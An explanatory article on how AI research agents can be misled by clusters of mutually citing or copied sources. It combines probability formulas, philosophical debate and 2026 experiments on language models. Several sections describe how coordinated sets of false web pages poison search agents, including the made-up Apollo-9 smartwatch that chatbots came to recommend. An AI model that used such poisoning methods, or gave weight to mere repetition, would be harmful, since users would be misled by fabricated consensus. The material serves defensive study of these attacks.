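# How AI research agents should weigh clusters of mutually citing sources

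## What mutually citing sources are and how they mislead a research agent

A research agent is an AI system that searches for documents, reads them and writes an answer that cites them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one, and a single run can visit hundreds of web pages. Readers tend to take agreement among many pages as a sign that a claim is sound, and they are often right to. But pages can also agree because one copied another, because their writers all learned the claim from the same source, or because one person runs all of them.

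A source cluster is a group of sources that cite, link to or copy one another much more than they do sources outside the group. A report is one document's assertion of a claim, and its origin is the observation, dataset, document or statement that the claim originally came from. Forty reports may have forty different origins or share a single one. A cluster captures an agent when the cluster's repetition of a claim leads the agent to adopt the claim or become too sure of it.

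### How an agent works, and where a cluster gets in

Research agents vary in design, but *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to research automation, finds them converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, model the agent's behaviour with three actions: searching the web, fetching a page and stopping.

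A research agent splits the user's question into smaller ones and writes searches for each. Later searches depend on what the agent has already read, and *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this feedback as a weak point in its own right. If the first few pages use a cluster's own term for something, the next query will probably contain that term, and the search engine will return more of the cluster. This can happen without anyone planning it, because the jargon of any small field has the same effect, but it can also be deliberate. *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that isolated false documents had little influence on an agent, while a coordinated set could pass for support from several sources and steer the follow-up questions.

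The search engine then returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and the agent chooses what to open. *MuninAI* (2026), an agent framework that research groups can run on their own machines, gathers roughly 100 candidates and selects 25 to 30 for full reading. A wire story in forty newspapers can fill many of those places, and a dissenting paper that the agent discards at this stage will not appear in the answer. Where a document appears in the list seems to matter much less than whether it appears at all. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) placed misleading documents at the front of the search results, at the back, or throughout them, and the agents adopted the false conclusion in 66.2%, 64.5% and 65.5% of their answers, respectively.

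At the reading step, agents sometimes rely on snippets without opening the pages behind them. Yu and colleagues found one model doing this in 20 of 100 hard browsing tasks. A snippet usually shows the claim but omits the line crediting a news agency or an earlier paper, so the agent misses the evidence that the claim was copied.

When the agent combines its sources, most systems leave the judgement of credibility to the language model, according to Luo and colleagues, and the model relies partly on how consistent the sources are. In two agent systems that Yu and colleagues examined, 10 and 23 of 100 answers ignored contradictions or relied on early or prominent sources. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept a false product claim fixed while increasing its apparent support. Across ten agents, the average score for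 recognising the bad evidence fell from 1.02 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 2. The most elaborate pages added ratings, certificates, reports and user feedback that seemed to corroborate the claim. The number of false pages stayed the same, so the fall reflects how well supported the claim looked rather than how many pages made it.

Zhu and colleagues found that repetition at this stage added little for open-source agents but much more for Google's Gemini Deep Research. Averaged over six pairings of open-source agent and language model, one misleading document raised the share of answers with the false conclusion from 0% to 54.7%. Three documents raised it to 61.0%, and five to 58.3%. For Gemini Deep Research, the share rose from 27% with one document to 54% with three. So a single document can mislead an agent, and a cluster makes some agents considerably more likely to go wrong. In the open-source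 systems, timing mattered more than the number of documents. A document that arrived just before the final synthesis led to the false conclusion 85.5% of the time, against 40.5% for one present from the start, perhaps because the agent did no later reading that could displace it.

The last step is citation. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked the links in cited answers from 14 models. For the leading commercial models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the stated facts only 39% to 77% of the time. Better citation would fix that problem but wouldn't stop an agent from counting copies as separate sources. If an agent cites five reprints of one story, each link works and each page supports what the agent wrote, so a reader who checks all five will be more confident in the claim.

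### How one biomedical claim gained authority

The best-documented case predates research agents. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced a single claim through the English-language medical literature. The claim was that β amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and injures the muscle fibres of patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Greenberg searched 766 candidate papers, found 242 that discussed the claim, and recorded every statement about it with its references. Of the 675 citations in the resulting network, 636 supported the claim, 18 were neutral and 21 were critical.

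Only a small number of experiments had tested the claim. The four papers with supportive data all came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers had data that weakened or refuted the claim. Three of these came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. Of those patients, 28 had no affected muscle fibres and the other seven had five or fewer, while a typical biopsy contains thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers. Yet 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers went to the four supportive ones. Later authors didn't mention the critical data, and nobody rebutted it.

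Meanwhile, papers with no data on the question were adding to the support for the claim. Greenberg counted citation paths, which are chains of papers linked by references. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. The critical view had 28 paths. About 95% of all paths ran through four review articles by one research group.

The large number of citation paths mostly reflects how densely the papers cite each other. Ten papers that each cite all the earlier ones produce 45 citations and 1,013 paths, even if none of the papers contains an experiment.

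The wording became more certain as papers cited one another. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease; a later one cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come first. Three papers cited a study as confirmation, although it had found no β amyloid or its precursor in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive citation paths. Eight of nine grant proposals that Greenberg obtained from the US National Institutes of Health also contained biased citation or invented support.

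Greenberg tested whether neglect had kept the critical papers from becoming authorities by simulating a network in which every supportive statement also cited comparable critical findings available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then became authorities too, by the same network measure that had identified the supportive ones.

Greenberg's study shows how far the apparent support for the claim had drifted from the evidence. In the literature, 636 citations supported the claim and 21 opposed it. Among papers with data, four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six opposed it. An agent that searched this literature and tallied support for the claim would have arrived at the citation count. Greenberg ran no experiments on the muscle disease, and the study leaves open whether the claim is true.

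### Kinds of cluster, by cause

Wire copy and syndication are the most ordinary kind. News agencies sell stories to many papers, and owners share articles across their titles. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. This is a lower bound because the sample left out many of the matching articles. Of the 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were wire copy, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. This kind of copying is innocent, and outlets usually state on the page where the story came from.

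Honest specialist communities also cite one another without meaning to mislead, because few others have written about their narrow question. In research on swimming pools and childhood asthma, five of the six most influential authors belonged to one research group, according to *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water*. The group may have been a closed circle, or it may simply have done most of the research. Greenberg's myositis researchers mostly fit this description. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a review of surgery to remove tumours that have spread to the lungs, describes another such community, in which authors who believed in the operation cited one another heavily while an article that questioned its effectiveness received two citations.

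Citation cartels are authors or journals that exchange citations to raise their standing. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* looks for such rings, and for people who may use their position in peer review to extract citations to their own work. This is misconduct, but the papers involved may be correct. Link farms, the web's counterpart, are pages that link to one another to raise a page's search rank. They distort search rankings and need not assert the claim an agent is checking.

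Some people publish coordinated sets of false sites to make a claim look true. China Media Project's *AI poisoning* (2026) recounts a Chinese television investigation that year, for which an industry insider used commercial software to publish specifications, reviews and expert endorsements for the Apollo-9, a smartwatch that did not exist. Within hours a popular chatbot was recommending the watch, and three days later several chatbots were. *EcoGEO* (2026) reports that, in experiments with another fictional product, a coordinated set of pages swayed search agents more than pages optimised one at a time.

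However, an agent can't reliably judge how much evidence a cluster contains from the motives behind it. A wire story reprinted in good faith by forty newspapers is still only one report, while a small group of specialists who cite one another may have ten separate datasets. An agent that discounted only dishonest clusters would still be misled by honest ones that repeat a single source.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

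Metales and colleagues separate four things that the word "independent" tends to blur.

Similar wording doesn't prove that two stories are related. In one labelled sample, 27 of the 150 matched pairs were unrelated stories that happened to share stock text, such as a login page or a paywall notice.

Derivation means that one report got its content from another, even if the wording is completely different. When Metales and colleagues had a language model rewrite 200 articles while keeping every fact, a detector that compares text linked none of the rewrites to their originals.

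Sources can avoid copying each other and still not have gathered their information separately. Two reporters who attend the same trial and interview different witnesses have gathered separately, but two who summarise the same press release have not, even if neither has seen the other's article. Two outlets that agree on a false story in advance have not done so either. Metales and colleagues examined 225 pairs of differently worded articles that seemed to cover the same event, and judged 100 pairs to be independent reports and 63 to come from the same source.

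Whether a claim is true is a separate question from whether its sources copied it or gathered their own data. Forty papers can copy a correct election result, and two laboratories can gather their own data and both be wrong, for instance because they bought the same antibody and it reacts to the wrong protein.

### Reliability, odds and independence

The antibody example shows that an agent needs to know whether two reports are likely to be wrong together, rather than whether their evidence was gathered separately. We can define the chance of shared error precisely using probability.

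A report's reliability is the probability that it is correct, taken alone. Suppose a newspaper is right about a certain kind of claim eight times in ten, whether the claim is true or false. Its reliability is 0.8, and it is four times as likely to assert the claim if the claim is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2).

Odds compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. A report with reliability r multiplies the odds by r/(1 − r). With r = 0.8, that factor is 4, so one report raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31%.

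A second newspaper, also with reliability 0.8, asserts the same claim. The two reports are independent given the truth if, once the truth is fixed, an error in one doesn't change the probability of an error in the other. In that case the second report multiplies the odds by 4 again, which makes them 16 to 9, or 64%. If the second newspaper instead copied the first without checking, it would have printed the claim whether or not it was true, so the odds stay at 4 to 9.

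Using log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turns the multiplication into addition. With natural logarithms, the claim starts at −2.20 and each independent report adds 1.39, so the first report raises it to −0.81 and the second to 0.58, where zero means even odds. If the second report is a copy of the first, it adds nothing. Many real pairs fall somewhere between a copy and full independence, so the second report should add more than 0 but less than 1.39.

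The words "given the truth" matter because independent reports also tend to agree. Two newspapers that never consult each other, each right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, will give the same answer 68% of the time, mainly because both are usually right. A copy differs from an independent confirmation because it repeats the original's errors. If a claim is false and the first newspaper reports it as true, an independent second newspaper has only a 20% chance of making the same mistake, while a copy is certain to make it.

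An agent can therefore make two opposite errors. The first is to count copies as confirmations, which would leave it 64% confident where the evidence supports 31%, or 99% confident with five reports from one origin. Metales and colleagues saw something like this when they showed phi4, a small language model, false claims about invented people. The model accepted 21% of the claims after seeing one report and 90% after seeing three identical reprints.

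The agent can also dismiss real agreement, and stay at 31% when two separate findings support 64%. A rule that counts every close-knit field as one source would make this mistake in any specialty small enough for its members to know each other's work. A suspicious agent can even give a claim less credence than a single source would justify. In the same experiments, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 64% of the false claims when it was given a single report. When it was given three reports and a note that all were reprints of one wire story, it accepted none of the claims, true or false, even though the reprints still amounted to one report.

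## How much evidence a group of related sources holds

Ten pages that assert the same claim can provide as little evidence as one report, if nine of them copied the tenth, or as much as ten reports, if all ten pages are independent given the truth. A group's effective number of sources is the number of independent reports that would provide the same amount of evidence.

### A formula for reports with a shared origin

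The calculation is easiest for a quantity, such as a company's revenue. Suppose an official document gets the revenue slightly wrong, and m journalists read it and each add a different small error of their own. Every journalist's figure then contains the document's error, which has variance (average squared size) σ², and the journalist's own error, which has variance ν².

If an agent averages the m figures, the journalists' own errors partly cancel, but the document's error stays. The average therefore has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. If k journalists had instead worked from k separate documents, both kinds of error would partly cancel, and the variance would be (σ² + ν²)/k. The effective number of sources is the value of k that makes the two variances equal:

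effective number = m / [1 + ρ(m − 1)], where ρ = σ²/(σ² + ν²)

Here ρ is the fraction of a report's error variance that comes from the shared document. It is also the correlation between the errors of any two reports, which measures their dependence. The group counts as one report when ρ is 1 and as m reports when ρ is 0.

Ten reports with a dependence of 0.8 are equivalent to 10/(1 + 0.8 × 9), or about 1.2, independent reports. If the claim started at odds of 1 to 9 and each report has reliability 0.8, the group raises the claim's probability from 10% to roughly 38%. One report would raise it to 31%, and ten independent reports would raise it to more than 99.99%.

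| Reports | Dependence 0.2 | Dependence 0.5 | Dependence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 3.57 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.25 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

The effective number of reports cannot exceed 1/ρ. At a dependence of ρ = 0.8, going from ten reports to a hundred raises the effective number by only 0.03.

Bara (2026) derived the formula for this setting in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.) Survey statisticians have long used the same correction to account for people from one neighbourhood tending to give similar answers. Bara points out that the formula is exact only if the errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with the same variance for every report and the same correlation between every pair.

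Clusters on the web often don't meet the condition of equal correlation. In a cluster of twelve pages, for example, ten might reprint one wire story and two might come from reporters who worked separately. The ten reprints together are worth one report and the other two pages are worth one each, for a total of 3. But if an agent averages the dependence over all 66 pairs of pages, it gets 0.68, and the formula then gives 1.4, which loses more than half the evidence. The agent should apply the formula separately to each group with a shared origin and add the results, as Bara does.

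### What the reports alone cannot reveal

The ceiling in the table is one case of a more general limit. Bara measures information by how much a set of reports reduces uncertainty about the truth, on average. Reports made only from one origin cannot together contain more information about the truth than the origin does, no matter how many there are. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, and does not require bell curves or equal correlations.

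Later reports can still add evidence within this limit. If two journalists summarise a 200-page inquiry and pick out different facts, an agent learns more from both summaries than from one, but no more than the inquiry contains. The limit holds only if the writers add nothing of their own. A language model that paraphrases an article may correct it from what it learned in training, which gives the paraphrase a second origin.

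To apply the formula, an agent has to know which reports share an origin, but Bara proved that it can't always determine this from the reports alone. Suppose a claim has even odds and the agent has two reports that it is true, each with reliability 0.7. If the second report is a copy of the first, the claim's probability is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 0.845. The agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports and their reliability must return the same answer in both. The best compromise is the midpoint, which is off by about 0.07 in either case.

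Similar wording is evidence of copying, but it doesn't reliably show how many origins a group of sources has. The output of a similarity filter that Bara tested barely changed with the true number of origins. An agent therefore needs evidence from outside the claims, such as credit lines, references and dates.

### An experiment with 1 to 32 reports

Bara also measured what happens when a system ignores shared origins. A small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo gave one segment's revenue directly, a second segment's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter, so the model had to work out the total. The memos were also slightly wrong about the revenue. A simple statistical program then combined the model's answers into one estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue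 95% of the time.

When the program treated all answers as independent, its intervals became far too narrow. They contained the true value 94.0% of the time with one reading of one memo, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 readings of the same memo. With 32 readings, the typical error was about five and a half times what the program's stated uncertainty implied.

Bara then kept the number of answers at 16 and varied the number of memos behind them. With a single memo, the intervals from the program that assumed independence contained the truth 40.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for a program that allowed for the shared memo. The gap shrank as the number of memos rose, and when each answer had its own memo, both programs reached 92.7%. The overconfidence therefore came from the shared origin, not from the number of answers.

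The program that allowed for the shared memo still fell short of 95% because it assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. The model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo, and the correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. Once the program also allowed for this correlation, its intervals contained the truth between 94.0% and 95.3% of the time for any number of readings from 1 to 32. Bara decided to test this correction only after seeing the simpler one fail, but estimated the correlation from separate data.

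Repeated errors of this kind matter for any agent that has several instances of one model read the same page. Bara's estimates imply that if the reading errors were independent, the dependence between two readings of a memo would be 0.33, and 32 readings would be worth 2.8 independent reports. With the repeated errors included, the dependence is 0.81 and the 32 readings are worth 1.2 independent reports.

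The experiment used one small model and one kind of artificial memo, so its percentages may not carry over to news articles or scientific papers. The better program also had an exact record of which answers came from which memo. An agent on the web has to estimate that, and its intervals will be less reliable when its estimate is wrong.

### Exact weights for yes-or-no claims

Most claims an agent checks are true or false, and the Gaussian formula only approximates the answer for these. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) built a small model in which the exact answer can be computed. They used it to test language models, some of which gave nearly exact answers, but the calculation is also useful outside such tests.

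In the model, a source judges whether a claim is true, and three reports pass on that judgment. The source may be wrong, and each report may reverse the source's judgment by mistake. Shao and colleagues kept the reliability of a single report at 0.65 and varied the dependence. At a dependence of 0.3, the source is right 74.9% of the time and each report reverses the source's judgment 19.9% of the time.

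Suppose all three reports assert the claim. If the claim is true, either the source was right and all three passed its view on correctly, or the source was wrong and all three reversed it. The combined probability is 0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³, or 0.387. If the claim is false, the probability of three assertions is 0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³, or 0.135. The three reports multiply the odds that the claim is true by 0.387/0.135, or 2.87. A single report multiplies them by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, and three independent reports would multiply them by 6.4. On the log-odds scale, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.702 independent ones.

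The table gives this weight at each level of dependence, alongside the weight from the Gaussian formula. Its last three columns give the error of three simple rules when an agent has two such sources with three reports each. The error is the average squared difference between the rule's probability and the exact one.

| Dependence | Exact weight of three agreeing reports | Gaussian formula | Error: count every report | Error: keep each source's earliest report | Error: one majority vote per source |
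|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the loss of evidence comes early. At a dependence of 0.3, the second agreeing report adds as much evidence as 0.53 of an independent report, and the third adds as much as 0.18. At 0.6, the second adds 0.24 and the third adds 0.03.

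For three reports, the Gaussian formula is at most about 10% too high at these levels of dependence, but the error is larger for large groups. However many reports there are, they can at best reveal what their shared source believed. At a dependence of 0.3, that source is right 74.9% of the time, which makes it worth 1.77 independent reports of reliability 0.65. The formula's limit for a large group at the same dependence is 3.33. At a dependence of 0.8, the two limits are much closer, at 1.11 and 1.25. So for yes-or-no claims, an agent that uses the formula on a large, loosely dependent group will still be overconfident.

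Of the three rules, counting every report is exact when the reports are independent but is the worst when they are highly dependent. Keeping only the earliest report shows the opposite pattern. Taking one majority vote per source also counts each source once, but it beats keeping the earliest report at every level below full dependence.

Taking a majority vote of a source's reports and using only its earliest report can give different results when the reports disagree. If two reports assert the claim and one denies it, the denial cancels one of the assertions, so the source's exact weight is one report in favor of the claim. A majority vote gives it that weight. But the earliest report will be the denial a third of the time, and then the agent wrongly counts the source against the claim.

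An agent that applies the count-once rule should therefore read several descendants of an origin and go with the majority, rather than keep the first page it found. A majority vote is also the safest of the three rules when the agent doesn't know how much the reports depend on each other. Its largest error in the table is 0.0188, compared with 0.0296 for counting every report and 0.0447 for keeping the earliest. These correspond to typical errors of about 14, 17 and 21 percentage points. The 14-point error occurs when three reports that look related are actually independent, and it would be larger for a larger group.

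A discount can also be too strong. Shao and colleagues tried a published formula that reduces each report's weight according to its overlap with the others. In their setting, it gave three agreeing reports a combined weight of 0.6, which is less than a single report should get. The formula was wrong even for exact copies, which can be handled without error by counting each source once.

### The dispute over dependent testimony

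Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person who follows someone else's opinion adds any evidence for it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considered a novice who must choose between two experts and is tempted to side with the one who has more supporters. Some of those supporters may be like a guru's followers, who believe whatever the guru believes. Goldman argued that such followers add no evidence, even though each is exactly as reliable as the guru.

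The argument uses the same odds as the calculations above. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y agrees. Together they multiply the claim's odds by the product of two ratios:

- the probability that X would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that X would assert it if it were false
- the probability that Y would agree with X if the claim were true, divided by the probability that Y would agree with X if it were false

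The first ratio is the evidence from X alone, and the second is what Y adds. A blind follower always agrees, so the second ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change. They also don't change if the follower repeats X's claims only 80% of the time, whether the claims are true or false, because 0.8/0.8 is also 1. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". To add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

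A critical follower meets that condition. Suppose X has reliability 0.8 and Y checks X's work, always accepting correct claims and catching half of the false ones. Y's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2. A claim that started at odds of 1 to 9 rises to 4 to 9 after X's report and to 8 to 9 after Y's agreement, a probability of 47%. An independent second report with the same reliability as X's would have raised the probability to 64%. Y's agreement adds half as much to the log-odds as that second report would, even though Y did no research of their own.

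Goldman concluded that a smaller group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable or more independent. Under the effective-number formula, for example, two independent experts count for more than ten experts whose dependence is 0.8, because the ten are equivalent to only 1.2 independent experts.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that novices often shouldn't decide by counting experts, but rejects the general principle that dependent opinions add nothing. Coady argues that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples don't make the principle plausible. The cancellation is simple algebra and holds whenever Y's two probabilities are equal, so the objection can succeed only where they differ. An agent usually has to guess whether they do. A newspaper that automatically reprints agency copy has a ratio of 1, while one whose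 editors sometimes reject a doubtful agency story has a ratio above 1.

Lackey went further in 2013 and argued that dependent opinions usually do add support. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett sets out Lackey's case and replies to it with the example of a student, Chad, who copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. On Lackey's view, Chad may exercise judgement in copying, either by checking the answer or by first satisfying himself that Beth is good at logic. Either way, his agreement seems to make the answer more credible.

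In the first possibility, Chad is again a critical follower. Barnett agrees that Chad then adds evidence, provided his checks sometimes lead him to change an answer. If he never changes one, an observer who knows this could have predicted his agreement and should ignore it.

In the second possibility, Chad's judgement is about Beth, not the answer. Barnett observes that Chad's assessment of her would be just as informative if he fell ill and missed the exam. In the formulas, it changes the reliability of Beth's report and doesn't add a second report. Suppose an agent can't tell whether a source has a reliability of 0.8 or is no better than a coin toss at 0.5, and considers both equally likely. The source's report then multiplies the odds by 1.86. If a careful outlet vets the source and decides to rely on it, the multiplier rises towards 4, the value for a source with a reliability of 0.8.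 Lackey is right that this kind of reliance carries evidence, but even a hundred more outlets that vet the source can't take the multiplier past 4.

Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent without any copying. In the example, one person tells the sex of a chicken from its head movements, and millions tell it from its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, the chicken is still equally likely to be either. The millions may never have met, but they all use the same method, so they are all wrong whenever it is wrong, and their judgments count as one report. For the same reason, an agent can't treat studies as independent merely because none of them cites another.

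Another of Barnett's examples shows a limit of the effective-number formula. Chad now rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. He is still right more often than not, and his errors are only partly correlated with hers. If Beth is right 80% of the time, the correlation is 0.58, and by the formula the pair would count as 1.26 reports. But Chad repeats Beth's answer five times in six whether it is right or wrong, so his ratio is 1 and the pair is worth only Beth's report. The formula fails here because it applies to several accounts of an origin the agent hasn't seen, and the agent has already seen this origin, which is Beth's report.

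Two news summaries of a study may be worth somewhat more than one, but once an agent has read the study correctly, summaries based only on it add no evidence. An agent's time is therefore often better spent reading the study than estimating how much the summaries depend on one another.

### Surprising agreement and shared evidence

In a related debate, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen held that when independent witnesses agree, the less probable their story was beforehand, the more probable it becomes. Olsson objected to this account and rejected a defence of it by Bovens, Hartmann and two colleagues. *Testimony* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2003) describes cases in which an initially less plausible report from several independent witnesses earns more confidence than a more plausible one.

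If each report always multiplies the odds by the same amount, Cohen's claim must be false, because lower starting odds then lead to lower final odds. But the multiplier can depend on how many ways there are to be wrong. Suppose two independent witnesses each identify a thief correctly 80% of the time and otherwise name an innocent suspect at random. With two equally likely suspects, each testimony multiplies the odds by 4, so if both witnesses name the same person, that person is 94% likely to be guilty. With eleven equally likely suspects, each is less likely to be guilty at the start, but a mistaken witness has only a one in ten chance of naming any particular innocent suspect. Each testimony therefore multiplies the odds by 40, and two that agree raise the probability of guilt to 99.4%.

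This extra confidence depends entirely on the witnesses being independent. If the second witness repeats the first, the probability is 80% whether there are two suspects or eleven. So when ten pages give the same oddly specific figure, an agent can infer that the figure is probably correct or that the pages share an origin, but it can't tell which from the agreement alone.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) make the required kind of independence more precise in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*. Two testimonies can be independent in the ordinary sense and still be no more trustworthy than one. Two are better than one if they are independent given whether the crime took place, but this condition is stronger than necessary. For example, when Y is a critical follower of X, Y's agreement adds evidence even though it depends partly on X.

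The jury is the closest match to an agent that reads many accounts of one origin. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each juror is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, point out that real jurors all see the same evidence, which may be misleading. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. An observer who knows that the defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit will expect the eleventh to acquit too, so the votes are not independent given the truth.

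Dietrich and List proved that as such a jury grows, the probability of a correct majority verdict approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. A single juror is then right 66% of the time, a majority of eleven jurors 84%, and a majority of a very large jury 90%. In earlier models, where jurors influenced one another but each still had some independent access to the truth, dependence only slowed the approach to certainty, as long as it wasn't too strong. When jurors rely on the same evidence and it might be misleading, adding jurors can't bring the verdict to certainty. If guilt and innocence were equally likely initially, even a unanimous guilty verdict from a jury of any size would leave at least a 10% chance of innocence, and a court that required 95% confidence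 could never convict without new evidence.

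## How language models weigh copied and related reports

The formulas give the weight that a group of related reports deserves, but most research agents rely on a language model to weigh the reports. In experiments from 2026, some models accepted a false claim far more often after seeing three copies of it, while others calculated almost exactly the right weight, as long as they knew how the reports were related.

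### Three copies of a false claim

Metales and colleagues tested how copied reports affect a model that has no other way to judge a claim. They attributed reports of 80 false claims about invented people to invented news outlets, and asked four models whether each claim was true. Two were small, compressed models, Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and phi4 (14 billion), and the others were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

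Without a report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims. The models accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones, so the experiment measures how far reports sway a model, not how well it detects lies. A model that weighed copies correctly would accept a claim as often after reading one report as after reading three copies of that report. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model accepted.

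| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6 | 21 | 93 | 64 |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71 | 90 | 100 | 76 |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0 | 62 | 100 | 61 |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| Three differently worded reports | 34 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Three copies, with a note that they share one source | 74 | 82 | 79 | 0 |
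| Three copies, with a table of original sources | 42 | 88 | 49 | 1 |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57 | 99 | 97 | 36 |

When three copies replaced a single report, phi4 switched from rejecting to accepting 55 of the 80 claims, and Llama 3.2 switched on 52. Neither model switched the other way on any claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro switched in both directions, and its net rise in acceptances was small enough to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly everything after one report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise.

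Llama 3.2 responded to the number of outlets, and accepted no claims when all three copies came from the same outlet. phi4 responded to both the number of outlets and repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more sensitive to wording, and accepted every claim after three differently worded reports. None of these features reliably indicates how many origins the reports have.

More copies didn't always make a model more likely to accept a claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten copies than after three. Some of phi4's answers ran past the length limit and counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate for ten copies only from 50% to 61%. Attributing the three copies to Reuters, AP and BBC News lowered acceptance from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, perhaps because identical text from three rival organisations looks suspicious.

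The note about a shared source had no significant effect on phi4 or Llama 3.2, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance to zero, compared with 64% for a single report. An agent that attached this note to the wrong reports could therefore make Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true news. A false note saying that the copies were independent didn't significantly raise acceptance in any model.

Part of Pro's reaction came from having to choose between true and false. When the models could also answer "unsure", Pro gave that answer for every claim that came with the note. This version of the test also shows that copies sway Pro. It called 11% of the false claims true after one report, 59% after three copies and 100% after three differently worded reports. Phi4's rate rose from 33% after one report to 96% after three copies.

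Copies had less influence when a model already knew the answer. With no reports, phi4 accepted 7% of false claims about well-known facts and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 6%. After three copies, they accepted 24% and 16%. Research agents often look up things their models don't know, so the results for invented people are probably more relevant to them. However, the models saw short reports from unknown outlets, and none of the four models is among the strongest now available.

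### Repetition and credible sources

Nothing contradicted the false claims in that experiment, but in *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave models two conflicting versions of a fact about a fictional person, place or organisation, each in a table attributed to a fictional source. They tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. When each version appeared once, 11 of the 13 models preferred versions from government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users.

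The researchers then set one government agency against social media users and gave the social media version more support. They measured how much this changed the probability of the model's answer, compared with when each side had one table.

| Support for the social media version | Average change in probability |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |
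| One table credited to two users | 6 points |

All 13 models switched from the government agency's version to the social media version when the social media table appeared twice, even if both copies came from the same user. They kept the agency's version when a single table named two users, so they were responding mainly to repeated text rather than to the number of sources.

Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Further training worked better. For Gemma 3 4B, combining it with a prompt about credibility reduced the effect by 78% when government sources were set against social media, although the training had used neither kind of source. All these models had to answer immediately, so the results may not hold for models that reason first.

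Both teams tested Llama 3.2 3B, but Metales and colleagues measured whether it accepted a claim, while Schuster and colleagues measured which of two answers it preferred. Three copies from one outlet never led the model to accept a claim, but a repeated table from one user changed its preference. These results are compatible because a repeated table can make one of two answers more probable without being enough to make a model call an unsupported claim true.

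Repetition also seems to matter less when a model only has to find an answer in documents that don't conflict. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) gave small open-weight models one to five documents about fictional events. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document didn't significantly increase the number of correct answers. Documents of different genres, such as a news story and a blog post, improved correctness by 17% to 47%. For questions like these, an agent could get more correct answers by replacing copies with other kinds of document.

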